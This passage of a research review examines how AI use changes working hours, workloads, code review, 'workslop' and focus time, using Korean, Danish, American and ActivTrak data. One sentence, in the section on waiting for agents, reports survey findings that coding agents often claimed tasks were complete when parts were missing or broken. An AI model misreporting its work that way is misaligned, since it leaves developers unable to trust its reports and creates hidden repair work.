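The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If AI had raised every user's output by 10%, regardless of how much time each had saved, the correlation would be zero even though output had risen. The correlation can also be negative when some users turn their gains into output. Suppose AI makes all users 25% more productive, and half of them produce the same amount in 20% less time while the other half work the same hours and produce 25% more. The first group reports a time saving and no extra output, and the second reports extra output and no time saving, so the correlation is −1, although half of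 the users have turned their whole gain into output. A mixture of such users and others who both save time and produce more could give a correlation near zero.

Errors in the answers would also push the correlation towards zero, and the output question may have confused some respondents. Over a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen since they started using AI. Some blamed their inexperience with the tools. Others may have left out whatever the AI produced, because the question asked about their "individual output volume". If their output did fall, some of the time they saved came from doing less work rather than working more efficiently.

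The rise in on-the-job leisure also looks too small to account for all the time saved. If someone actively works 36 of her 40 hours and cuts that work time by 3.8%, she saves nearly 1.4 hours. Spending all of it on leisure at work would raise her leisure share by 3.4 percentage points, more than the observed 1.3. The rest of the saved time may have gone into shorter days, or the two averages may cover different groups of users. On-the-job leisure absorbed some of the saved time in South Korea, but these figures do not establish that it absorbed most of it.

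### Danish payroll records

Surveys cannot show whether AI changes what employers record and pay, so Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) links the survey answers of 25,000 Danish workers to monthly payroll data. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, lawyers, teachers and software developers. They answered the survey in late 2024, and the payroll data run to December of that year.

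Users saved an average of 3.0% of their working hours, close to the Korean figure. Marketing professionals saved 6.1% and software developers 5.6%, but teachers only 0.7%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated these savings from answers given as ranges, counting "less than 15 minutes per day" as 7.5 minutes, for example, and adjusted for how often each person used AI.

The study then compared users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, users already earned about 9% more than non-users where employers encouraged AI use and 4% more elsewhere. These gaps did not grow afterwards. The results rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours, and the study found no effect on earnings even among people who used AI every day or saved more than an hour on the days they used it. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said AI had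 not affected their earnings.

In a 40-hour week, a 3% saving is 72 minutes, while a 2% change in recorded hours is 48 minutes. If users had taken all of their saved time as shorter official hours, the payroll data should have shown it. Their pay also did not rise on average, so they had little extra income to make them want more free time. The saved time must mostly have stayed within the recorded working day, as extra work or slack.

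The workers' own answers suggest that saved time goes to extra work. Among users who saved time, 85% chose spending more time on other tasks, 29% doing more of the same task, 7% more breaks and 6% more leisure. These figures show what workers "expect" to do if AI saves time on a task, not how they actually used the time. Workers could choose several answers, and the survey did not measure how many minutes went to each. Some may also have been reluctant to choose more breaks in a survey about their job, even though Statistics Denmark promised confidentiality.

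In answer to a separate question, 12% of users whose employers had taken no steps to promote AI said it had increased their workload, and 8% had taken on entirely new kinds of task. The share with new tasks was around 17% where employers had encouraged AI, provided a chatbot or offered training. These tasks included drafting content with AI, checking its output and fitting it into existing procedures. People who saved more time were also more likely to report new tasks, which is consistent with new work filling the saved time. But most users had no new tasks, so the time they saved went to work they already had, or to slack they did not mention.

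Comparing users with non-users would miss any change that affected both equally. If AI led clients to expect more from every lawyer, for example, the hours of users and non-users would rise together. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also looked at whole occupations. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20% after ChatGPT's release. A 10% rise in their hours, similar in proportion to the American estimate, would have raised it to almost 22%.

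Studies that compare occupations can produce different results on pay from studies that compare AI users with non-users. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in occupations highly exposed to AI. Comparing occupations can capture benefits that reach a whole occupation, which comparing users with non-users cannot. But it also captures anything else that raised pay in the exposed occupations at the time.

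### How the three results could fit together

The studies measure different kinds of hours. The American diaries count all work on a person's main job, including work at home in the evening. The Danish data come from payroll records, which may leave out unpaid overtime and cannot show whether someone was busy. The Korean survey asked for hours of active work. An accountant might save 90 minutes a week with AI, spend 30 of them chatting with colleagues and 60 on a new client, and then answer that client's messages for two hours in the evenings. In the Korean survey, she would report a time saving and more leisure on the job. Her payroll record would show no change, and her diaries would show a longer week.

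The Danish and Korean answers about how workers use the saved time may also conflict less than they seem to. Suh and Oh asked about output separately for each task. A worker who saves an hour on reports and uses it to visit customers may well say that her output of reports is unchanged. Her answer would seem to show that she kept the hour for herself, even though she moved it to another task, as most Danish users expected to do.

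Bargaining power could explain why hours rose in the United States but not in Denmark. In the model Jiang and colleagues use, hours grow most where workers have the least bargaining power. Around 90% of workers in the 11 Danish occupations were in the public sector or in larger private firms, where collective agreements are common. However, in software development, where collective agreements leave pay almost entirely to negotiation within each firm, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no clear effect on earnings or employment.

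These explanations can explain why the estimates differ in direction, but hardly why the American one is so large. Unpaid evening work would have to average several hours a week across exposed occupations within a year of ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used AI than do now. The Danish study is stronger evidence on how AI use affects official hours and pay, because it identifies who used AI and follows the same people over time. It has little evidence on unpaid work and slack beyond workers' own expectations.

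All three studies also predate the AI agents of 2026 and cover only small time savings. An employee who saves 70 or 90 minutes a week can lose them to longer lunches and a few extra requests without her or anyone else noticing. That is much less likely for the 9% of American workers in the Northeastern survey who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week. Saving a full working day each week should change how much they produce, how many people their employers need or how long they work.

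## How AI use adds tasks and passes work to colleagues

Most Danish users who saved time with AI expected to spend it on other tasks. Payroll records cannot show where those tasks come from, but observing people at work may. Aruna Ranganathan, whose remark about additional tasks Newport relied on, and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, observed employees at an American technology company with a staff of about 200. In their first findings, published in Harvard Business Review in February 2026, they concluded that AI had intensified work there. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

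### What Ranganathan and Ye observed

According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the researchers visited the company two days a week from April to December 2025. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, where Ye and Ranganathan work, that she attended meetings, joined everyday conversations and watched how people moved between tasks and tools. The pair also held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and operations. They asked people to describe their work step by step and say what they now attempted that they would not have tried before.

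The most visible change was that people's jobs broadened. ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* reports that product managers wrote code and researchers took on engineering work. Employees found this empowering, and the company needed less outside help and fewer new hires. Some of the extra work would therefore have been done by a contractor or a new hire, while other tasks would not have been attempted at all without AI.

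Work also spread into breaks, as people sent prompts during lunch, before meetings or in the evening when an idea came to them. A prompt takes only a moment to write, so it hardly feels like starting work, but the person then has to read the answer. Ye said this removed some of the natural stopping points in the day.

Finally, employees kept several pieces of work going at once. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the original article's examples, which include writing code by hand while an AI tool generated another version, running several agents in parallel, and reviving long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Willison, a software developer, recognised the pattern and said he often works on two or three projects at once. Switching between tasks may take time and attention, and each additional task produces output that somebody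 has to check.

### How extra tasks become expected

Suppose a product manager wants a small dashboard that shows customer complaints. She used to either ask an engineer and wait weeks or do without. With an AI tool, she builds it in an afternoon. Two colleagues like it and ask for their own, and her manager starts to treat such dashboards as part of her job without removing any of her other work. To keep up, she uses AI for more of her old work too, and comes to depend on it to meet her normal workload. As she gets better at using it, more tasks start to look feasible.

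Ye described this to Counts as a vicious cycle in which greater capability leads to more output, which raises expectations and pushes people to expand their work again. The cycle can start without a price cut increasing demand, because workers think of the first extra task themselves, but rising expectations make it hard to stop.

Ranganathan and Ye have stronger evidence for the start of the loop than for the rest. They saw people take on new tasks, but Ye said only that expectations "can gradually reset" and that a cycle "can form". The interviews suggest why workers might not notice the loop in time. People described momentum when they talked about prompting and experimenting, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect when they talked about their work as a whole.

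The study covers one company, which offered AI subscriptions to all staff but did not require anyone to use them. The heaviest users were probably the keenest employees, who may volunteer for extra work with or without AI. The study also had no comparison group, and jobs at a small technology company can widen over eight months because the company is growing or a colleague has left. Observation and interviews are good ways to learn how AI adds work, but they cannot establish how many hours it adds or how common the pattern is elsewhere.

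*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes among 802 developers at another company, a mid-sized software firm, between January 2024 and April 2026. When managers started using AI, they wrote about 86% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting them. The increase for engineers was 27% to 42%, depending on their level. The paper suggests that managers who had written little code were now contributing more. The share of developers' activity outside normal hours also rose from 7% to 11%. But in June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year, so some of this increase may have been a response to the target.

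Ranganathan and Ye propose that teams agree on an "AI practice", meaning rules for when and how they use AI tools. Teams would pause before major decisions to raise a counterargument or connect the decision to the organisation's goals. They would batch non-urgent updates and protect periods of focused work, so that people don't react to every AI output as it appears. They would also set aside time to check in and talk with colleagues.

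The researchers suggest these rules but report no results from teams that have tried them. A company with many similar teams could test them by choosing half at random to adopt them first. The rules might slow the pace of work, but they do little about rising expectations. The product manager could have two protected hours every morning and still have two dashboards to deliver to her colleagues. She would also need her manager to remove an old task when she takes on a new one.

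### When one person's saving costs others more

When people use AI to take on tasks outside their usual job, they can create work for their colleagues. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, engineers had to review code from colleagues who had been "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code. A product manager who reports the time they saved this way would not count the time an engineer spent reviewing the code.

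The same calculation applies to documents:

*Team's time saved = sender's time saved − (number of readers × extra minutes per reader)*

Suppose a sender saves 30 minutes by letting an AI tool write a document, but the result is long and vague, so each of four readers needs 10 extra minutes. The readers lose 40 minutes, so the team loses 10 overall. With three readers, the team would break even. With 200 readers, nine extra seconds each would cancel the saving.

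Editing can reverse the result. If the sender spends 15 minutes tightening the text and this cuts each reader's extra reading time from 10 minutes to 2, she still saves 15 minutes and the four readers lose 8 in total, so the team gains 7. But the 32 minutes that her editing saves all go to her colleagues, so a sender who considers only her own time will skip it.

Jonathan Grudin pointed out in 1994 that software for groups can benefit one participant by giving work to another. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) connects his work to the problem of AI users passing work to colleagues. AI makes such transfers easier because it lets people produce long documents quickly.

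Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees and asked what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. In 187 of about 990 answers (18.9%), respondents objected that coworkers' AI use moved work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, read unnecessary text or redo work that they could have given to an AI tool themselves. One respondent described a coworker who used AI to summarise the respondent's own document and then asked whether the summary was correct. Others complained about AI-generated documents that came with a note asking the reader to check them for accuracy, which one respondent compared to subcontracting.

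The 18.9% does not measure how often this happens. The question asked for opinions about good practice, so some people may have mentioned a problem they rarely see, and others who see it every week may have written about something else. A larger share, 63.6%, said that people should read and verify AI-assisted work before passing it on to colleagues.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that tools attach a short summary to such work of who is accountable for it, what AI contributed, what someone has checked and what remains uncertain. This could save readers from rechecking claims. It would also take the sender time, and an unchecked summary would be another document to verify.

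### Code review when output doubles

The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target in April 2026, ten months after setting it. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own AI use. They could not establish how much of the rest of the increase came from AI.

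Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped largely by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, and using automated AI review on a larger share, up from about 19% to 84%.

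Human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with comments still rose by roughly two thirds, about in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Extra reviewing therefore did not take up all the time that authors saved, and much of the additional code got less human attention.

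Whether this harmed the software is uncertain. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but these measures miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

After the target was set, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, even after adjusting for size. They attracted about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Because a pull request can sit untouched for days, the delay doesn't measure how long reviewers spent working.

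In open-source projects, extra review can fall on a few experts. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code and is separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that Dillon and colleagues tested. The projects became more productive, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more code, but that code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own coding output fell by 19%.

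Reviewing 6.5% more code would take up 19% of core developers' coding time only if they had already spent about three times as long reviewing as coding, or if each review now took much longer. The additional rework makes longer reviews plausible, but some of the decline in coding may have had another cause.

### Workslop and the time needed to repair it

Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Slides may look finished but omit context a colleague needs, so she has to work out what the sender meant, ask, or remake them.

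In August and September 2025, the team surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. The researchers described workslop to respondents without using the word, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported. Some 40% had received it in the previous month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost at $186 per employee a month and, assuming 40% of employees are affected, $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

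Much of this time would have been lost even without AI. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB, a magazine for accountants, that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the monthly cost from $186 to about $32, and the large company's annual cost from $9 million to about $1.5 million.

In the preprint *Workslop*, Liebscher and others from the team later reported similar results for 962 full-time desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop, and they spent about 3.4 hours a month reading, discussing, revising or redoing it. Averaged over the whole sample, that is about 18 minutes a week. The median recent AI user in the Census survey reported saving one to two hours a week, so workslop on this scale would reduce the overall saving but not cancel it. The loss can still be serious for recipients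 who save no time with AI themselves. Because the same team produced both sets of figures, the second supports the first less strongly than an independent survey would.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. If each instance takes nearly two hours, 3.4 hours a month means that recipients deal with fewer than two instances. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* estimates that 15.4% of all work received is workslop, which would mean that people receive no more than about a dozen pieces of work a month. That is very few for an office job, unless people aren't counting emails and other small items.

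Recipients also often have to guess whether AI was involved. Some of the Microsoft employees surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues took stock phrases and long dashes as signs that nobody had reviewed a text. Recipients might therefore count a poor memo that a person wrote in this style as workslop, and not notice when AI helped produce good work.

People who send workslop are often similar to those who receive it, and 52.7% of the later sample admitted to sending at least some. Sending was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, worked where the organisation encouraged its use, or did not feel safe speaking up at work. Employers who push AI use may therefore create more repair work for their staff, although a survey at one point in time cannot show that the encouragement caused people to send more workslop.

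### Evidence that AI removes tasks

Some evidence suggests the opposite, that AI use shifts people from peripheral work towards the work they are best at. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied 187,489 open-source developers from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub had given some of them free access to Copilot based on an internal ranking. Developers just above and below the cut-off should have been much alike, so the researchers could compare them almost as if GitHub had assigned access at random.

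Among developers with free access, the share of activity that went to coding rose by 12% and the share that went to project management fell by 25%, according to LaMontagne, in *Beyond Productivity*. Project management includes discussing bugs and reviewing other people's changes. The developers also worked more independently and explored more unfamiliar projects and programming languages. The shift from project management to coding was larger among less able developers. Hoffmann told GitHub's *Inside the research* that the results were strongest in the first year. GitHub supported the study financially, and two of the five researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

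Project management can become a smaller share of a developer's activity even if she does as much of it as before. Suppose she used to make 100 coding contributions and 50 project management contributions a month, and now makes 150 and 50. Coding rises from 67% to 75% of her activity, an increase of about 12%, and project management falls from 33% to 25%, a decrease of 25%. These are the changes LaMontagne reports, yet the developer does a third more work in total. Hoffmann told GitHub that developers reduced their project management, but we can't tell that from the shares alone. His co-author Frank Nagle expects total work to grow, because people do more coding when it becomes cheaper.

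Hoffmann and colleagues measure a different effect from Xu and colleagues, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Hoffmann and colleagues compare developers with and without free access to the tool, so they mainly capture how a person's own access changes her work. Xu and colleagues, who found that experienced developers reviewed more and coded less, follow core developers after the tool became available to everyone, including the people whose code they review. A developer may well gain coding time from her own AI tool and lose some of it to reviewing code that other people wrote with theirs.

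In the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment, Dillon and colleagues found that workers changed behaviour they could adjust alone more than behaviour that required coordination with colleagues. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) summarises the experiment as finding that access to the tool did not change the number or mix of workers' tasks. This does not rule out the wider jobs that Ranganathan and Ye saw a year later. A tool that writes whole programs gives a product manager a reason to take on engineering work, while an assistant for email and documents gives little. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) similarly concludes that whether AI changes the mix of work or only its volume depends on what the tool does.

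More workers report losing tasks to AI than gaining them. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 2,021 American adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses. Among employed respondents who had used AI in the past week and used it at least as much for work as for personal purposes, 27% said AI had replaced some of their tasks and 21% said they had started doing new ones because of it.

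Nearly half of the workers with new tasks had lost none, which implies that about 10% of the whole group only gained tasks, 16% only lost them, 11% did both and 63% reported neither. The whole group included at most about 500 people, so the true gap between the 27% who lost tasks and the 21% who gained them could be several points smaller or larger.

Some users may also credit AI with changes that had other causes. *From Exposure to Adoption* raises this problem for the Danish users who reported new tasks, because firms that are already reorganising their work may be quicker to adopt AI.

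Even an exact count of these workers would not show whether AI had added or removed work overall. Someone who no longer summarises documents and someone who now runs a weekly data analysis each count once, even if the first saves ten minutes and the second spends an afternoon. A developer who now reviews twice as many pull requests has neither gained nor lost a task, so she would probably be among the 63%.

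## Focus time, interruptions and switching between tasks

A developer who now reviews twice as many pull requests may work the same hours but get less done on her own program, because each review interrupts her work on it. Psychologists had studied how such switches hurt performance long before AI tools arrived. It is harder to establish how many switches AI adds, and the most quoted figures come from ActivTrak's monitoring data.

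### What it costs to switch tasks

People who start a new task often keep thinking about the last one. The management researcher Sophie Leroy called this "attention residue" in *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?* (2009). In two experiments, participants who had to leave one task unfinished found it hard to stop thinking about it and did worse on the next. Even finishing the first task did not always clear it from their minds, and they stopped thinking about it most easily when they had finished it under time pressure.

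Leroy and Theresa Glomb found a partial remedy in experiments in 2018. People who briefly noted where they had stopped and what they would do next concentrated better on the task that had interrupted them.

In 2005 Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, and two colleagues reported on 24 office employees whose working days they had observed in detail. When employees resumed interrupted work on the same day, they returned to it after about 25 minutes on average. They spent those minutes on other work, usually at least two other tasks, so the figure mostly reflects how long they were away. Articles often quote a similar figure, however, as the time a person needs to regain concentration.

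In a laboratory experiment that Mark and two colleagues published in 2008, participants answered emails either with or without interruptions. The interrupted participants finished sooner and did no worse, apparently because they worked faster to make up for lost time. They also reported more stress, frustration and effort. On simple tasks, then, interruptions may make work more unpleasant without reducing output.

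Demanding tasks can suffer more, because they may need a long stretch of unbroken thought. Suppose a worker reserves 120 minutes for such a task, something interrupts her every 15 minutes, and she needs 5 minutes to get into the task each time she starts. Ignoring the length of the interruptions themselves, she has this much usable time:

*Usable time = length of block × (1 − time to re-enter ÷ time between breaks)*

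She gets eight stretches of 10 usable minutes, or 80 minutes in total.

| Break every | Usable minutes out of 120 | Longest usable stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 100 | 25 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 110 | 55 minutes |
| No breaks | 115 | 115 minutes |

If she is interrupted every 15 minutes, she has 80 usable minutes, 35 fewer than in an undisturbed block. That is all she loses if she is working through a list of small jobs. But she cannot solve a problem that takes 45 minutes of continuous thought. Interruptions every half hour leave her 100 usable minutes, but still no stretch long enough for that problem.

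### How waiting for AI agents adds switches

While an AI agent works, the person who started it can watch it or do something else. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) is about designing for short waits, when neither option works well.

Suppose an agent needs six minutes, and the worker takes five minutes to get into another demanding task and five more to get back to the agent's work. If she switches, she has only one useful minute before the agent finishes, so she would do better to watch. With these re-entry times, switching is worthwhile only if the wait is longer than ten minutes. If she answers a message instead, she loses perhaps half a minute each way and gains five minutes. Short waits therefore favour the shallow work that Newport worries about.

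Agents that run for hours could have the opposite effect, since they leave the worker a long stretch for other work. That advantage disappears if the agent keeps stopping for input, or if the worker runs several at once. Three agents that each need input every 45 minutes, at evenly spaced times, interrupt her every 15 minutes.

Agents also interrupt people when they fail. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, 37% of developers often had to restart sessions that had become too long or confused. 39% hit a usage limit before a task was complete, and 25% lost progress when the agent's working context reset unexpectedly. 41% often found that an agent had reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. A developer who has stopped thinking about such a task then has to return to it. Most still found the agents worthwhile, and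 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

Computer logs offer some evidence that AI users switch tasks more often. *Evolving with AI* (2026) counted how often developers returned to their coding program from another window. The monthly count per device rose by an average of 6.4 each month among AI users and fell by 7.6 among non-users. If both trends continued for a year, AI users' monthly count would rise by 168 relative to non-users', or about eight returns per working day. In the study's survey, about as many developers said AI had increased their switching as said it had reduced it.

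More window switches do not necessarily mean more interruptions. If a developer asks a chatbot in her browser about the function she is writing, she switches windows twice but keeps working on the same problem.

*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 415 developers, provides very weak evidence about interruptions. It reports that 76.3% of frequent AI users gave no positive answer about reductions in interruptions, but neither of the two questions behind its "efficiency and flow" category measured them. The questions asked how long developers spent on each work item and how much they browsed the web for personal reasons. In the written comments, one developer credited AI with "fewer mundane tasks, more focus time", while another reported losing "the ability to quickly focus".

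### Two different 9% declines in ActivTrak's data

ActivTrak's March 2026 report covers the years 2023 to 2025 and contains two declines of 9%, which are easy to confuse:

- AI users' daily focus time fell by 9%, while that of non-users barely changed. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) puts the fall at 23 minutes a day.
- The average focused session of all employees shortened by 9%, from 14 minutes 23 seconds in 2023 to 13 minutes 7 seconds in 2025.

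Only the first decline separates AI users from other people, but Fortune cited the second as evidence that employees sacrifice time for deep thought after adopting AI.

The 23-minute fall in AI users' daily focus time does not fit well with the rest of the report. ActivTrak divides productive time into focus, collaboration and multitasking. Subtracting the other two from its totals leaves the average employee with about 4 hours 15 minutes of focus a day in 2023 and 4 hours 11 minutes in 2025, a fall of only four minutes. If the 80% of employees who used AI had each lost 23 minutes, the average would have fallen by about 18. Even if only 53% had lost that much, the share using AI in 2023, it would have fallen by 12. The group of AI users grew a great deal between those years, so its average may have changed partly because different people joined it. ActivTrak does not state whether it followed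 the same users over time for this comparison.

ActivTrak's previous annual report (2025) had already found that AI users had 27 fewer minutes of focus time a day than non-users and 17 more minutes of collaboration. That gap could come from their jobs as easily as from their AI tools.

Employees overall spent more time collaborating and multitasking, and most of that increase did not come out of focus time. Collaboration rose by 13 minutes a day to 52, and multitasking by 10 minutes to 93, while focus time fell by 4 minutes. Focus time dropped from 63% to 60% of computer time, mostly because people spent more time on everything else. That drop is small compared with the gap between people who worked only in an office (64%) and those who worked mostly remotely (56%).

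The shorter average session length doesn't show how many long sessions remain. Nine sessions of 5 minutes and one of 85 average 13 minutes, and so do ten sessions of 13 minutes, but only the first set includes a session long enough for a problem that needs 45 minutes. A count of sessions longer than 45 minutes would be a better measure of deep work than an average.

Press coverage often left out the report's better news. The average workday, measured from the first computer activity to the last, shortened by nine minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. The share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%, and the share with what ActivTrak considers a healthy workload rose from 66% to 75%. However, ActivTrak bases burnout risk on how often people exceed their employer's target for productive hours, so someone exhausted after a normal day would not count. Average productive time on Saturdays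 also rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, a sign of extra work.

Stretches of work without personal activity also lengthened from about 24 to 27 minutes, even as focused sessions got shorter. Employees seem to have switched more often between work tasks and less often between work and personal websites.

ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) suggests that AI has taken over some mental effort, but also raises the possibility that it makes people shift their attention faster and more often. The monitoring data cannot distinguish between the two.

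### Did time spent on email double?

ActivTrak compared 10,584 users before and after they adopted AI, and reported that time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. Time in every work category it measured rose, by between 27% and 346%.

ActivTrak published no comparison with people who had not adopted AI, so the increases could include changes that affected everybody. They are also too large to be plausible as changes in total working time. If every category grew by at least 27%, total time did too, and someone who started with the 2023 average of 6 hours 17 minutes of productive time would have ended up with about eight hours. Across all employees, productive time rose by only 19 minutes over two years, while the workday got shorter. The before-and-after group, about 6% of the full sample, would have to be very unusual to explain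 the difference.

The same comparison shows total collaboration time rising by only 5%, although ActivTrak counts chat and messaging as collaboration. Unless some other kind of collaboration decreased, both figures can be right only if chat started at about 3% of collaboration time, or less than two minutes a day.

One possible explanation is that ActivTrak averaged each person's percentage change. Suppose nine people spend 60 minutes a day on email both before and after adoption, while a tenth goes from 2 minutes to 22. The tenth person's increase is 1,000%, so the average increase is 100%, but the group's total email time rises by less than 4%. Incomplete records could produce a similar result. If the software had recorded someone for only half of the 180 days before adoption, her total time in every program would appear to double afterwards. ActivTrak does not explain its calculation in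 enough detail to rule out either problem.

The small amount of AI use makes a true doubling of email time even less likely. Most AI users in ActivTrak's records spend less than 1% of their work hours in AI tools, or under about four minutes in a seven-hour day. Workers in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial already spent over two hours a day on email, so a 104% increase would add nearly two and a half hours.

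### Why ActivTrak's later reports seem to disagree

ActivTrak published two further analyses in 2026. In July, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) reported that the deepest AI users had shorter workdays than moderate users. In late October, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (ActivTrak, 2026) instead linked AI use to longer workdays. *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes the October sample and definitions.

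| ActivTrak analysis | People and period | Comparison | Average workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 163,638 employees, 2023 to 2025 | All employees in 2023 and in 2025 | 8h 53m and 8h 44m |
| July 2026 | 120,620 employees, late 2025 to mid-2026 | Deepest and moderate AI users | 6h 46m and 7h 5m |
| October 2026 | 9,140 knowledge workers, April to September 2026 | AI users and non-users | 8h 24m to 9h 6m, and 7h 36m |

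In July, both groups of AI users had workdays more than an hour and a half shorter than the 2025 average for all employees. The difference is so large that the company probably changed either how it measured a workday or which days it counted.

The definition of an AI user also changed. The March report counted 80% of employees as users, but *ActivTrak CEO* (Farris, 2026) gives 43% for the July sample. The July analysis sorted people into stages by quarter, so it may have excluded those who had tried AI earlier in the year and stopped.

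The results for the heaviest users may differ partly because the thresholds differed. In July, the deepest stage required frequent daily use of AI and more than 10% of a person's time in AI tools. In October, heavy users had to spend more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools, over at least five sessions. A percentage is easier to reach in a short day, while a fixed number of minutes is easier to reach in a long one. For example, 40 minutes is more than 10% of a six-hour day but below the 45-minute threshold, while 50 minutes is above that threshold but less than 10% of a nine-hour day. Even if AI had no effect on working hours, these definitions would tend to make the deepest users' days look short in July and the heavy users' days look long in October.

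The July result also rests on just 2,369 of the 120,620 employees, the only ones who had reached the deepest stage of AI use. ActivTrak's own staff interpret it in different ways. Altemus, who manages the research group, concludes that these users are saving time and working "smarter". Farris, the chief executive, emphasises that the share of people with a healthy workload is about five percentage points lower among deep users than among moderate users, and about the same as among people who barely use AI. Farris advises most organisations to aim for moderate use. The data don't measure what anyone produced in the shorter day, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

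In the October analysis, workdays were about 48 to 90 minutes longer for AI users than for non-users, depending on the group. It is unclear whether heavy users had the longest days. They worked 18 minutes more outside scheduled hours than non-users, but this work took up almost the same share of the day in both groups (32.3% for heavy users and 31.9% for non-users). If these are shares of the whole workday, heavy users' days lasted about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range for AI users. Even non-users would then have worked almost two and a half hours a day outside their schedules, which is odd. The schedules in the software may not match people's real ones.

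Heavy users averaged 37.8 minutes of uninterrupted focus, 22% less than the 48.2 minutes averaged by light users, who spent under 10 minutes a day in AI tools. This comparison leaves out people who don't use AI at all. Both averages are about three to four times the 13 minutes in the March report, which again suggests a difference in measurement rather than a real increase in focus.

Heavy users switched applications 15.2% more often than non-users, but that is only 1.1 switches an hour instead of 0.95, or about one extra switch in an eight-hour day. The measure probably leaves out most switching, given Microsoft's finding, quoted in ActivTrak's March report, that meetings, emails or notifications interrupt employees every two minutes.

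The kind of tool made a bigger difference. People whose AI was built into their main work application switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used AI in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times. An employer who wants less switching might reduce it more by choosing built-in tools than by limiting AI use, unless the difference arises because people whose jobs already involve more switching prefer the browser.

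None of these comparisons shows that AI lengthened anyone's workday. A consultant and a payroll clerk may work different hours whether or not they use AI. Such differences between jobs probably matter more than the tendency of busy people to be more interested in AI. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, that tendency was slight among otherwise similar workers. ActivTrak itself found only an eight-minute gap between the workdays of AI users and non-users in its 2025 report.

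### What changed when workers got Copilot at random

Each firm in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial randomly chose which of its volunteers got access, so differences between jobs or employers should not distort the results. The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence about cause and effect than ActivTrak's comparisons, although it tested an earlier tool.

Dillon and colleagues found these effects on the average week:

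| Measure | Before the trial | Effect of access | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email time | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −18 minutes | −50 minutes |
| Concentration time | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

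The drop in email time appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the study. Workers did not take longer to reply to messages. After-hours email also fell, so they were not just moving email from the workday to the evening.

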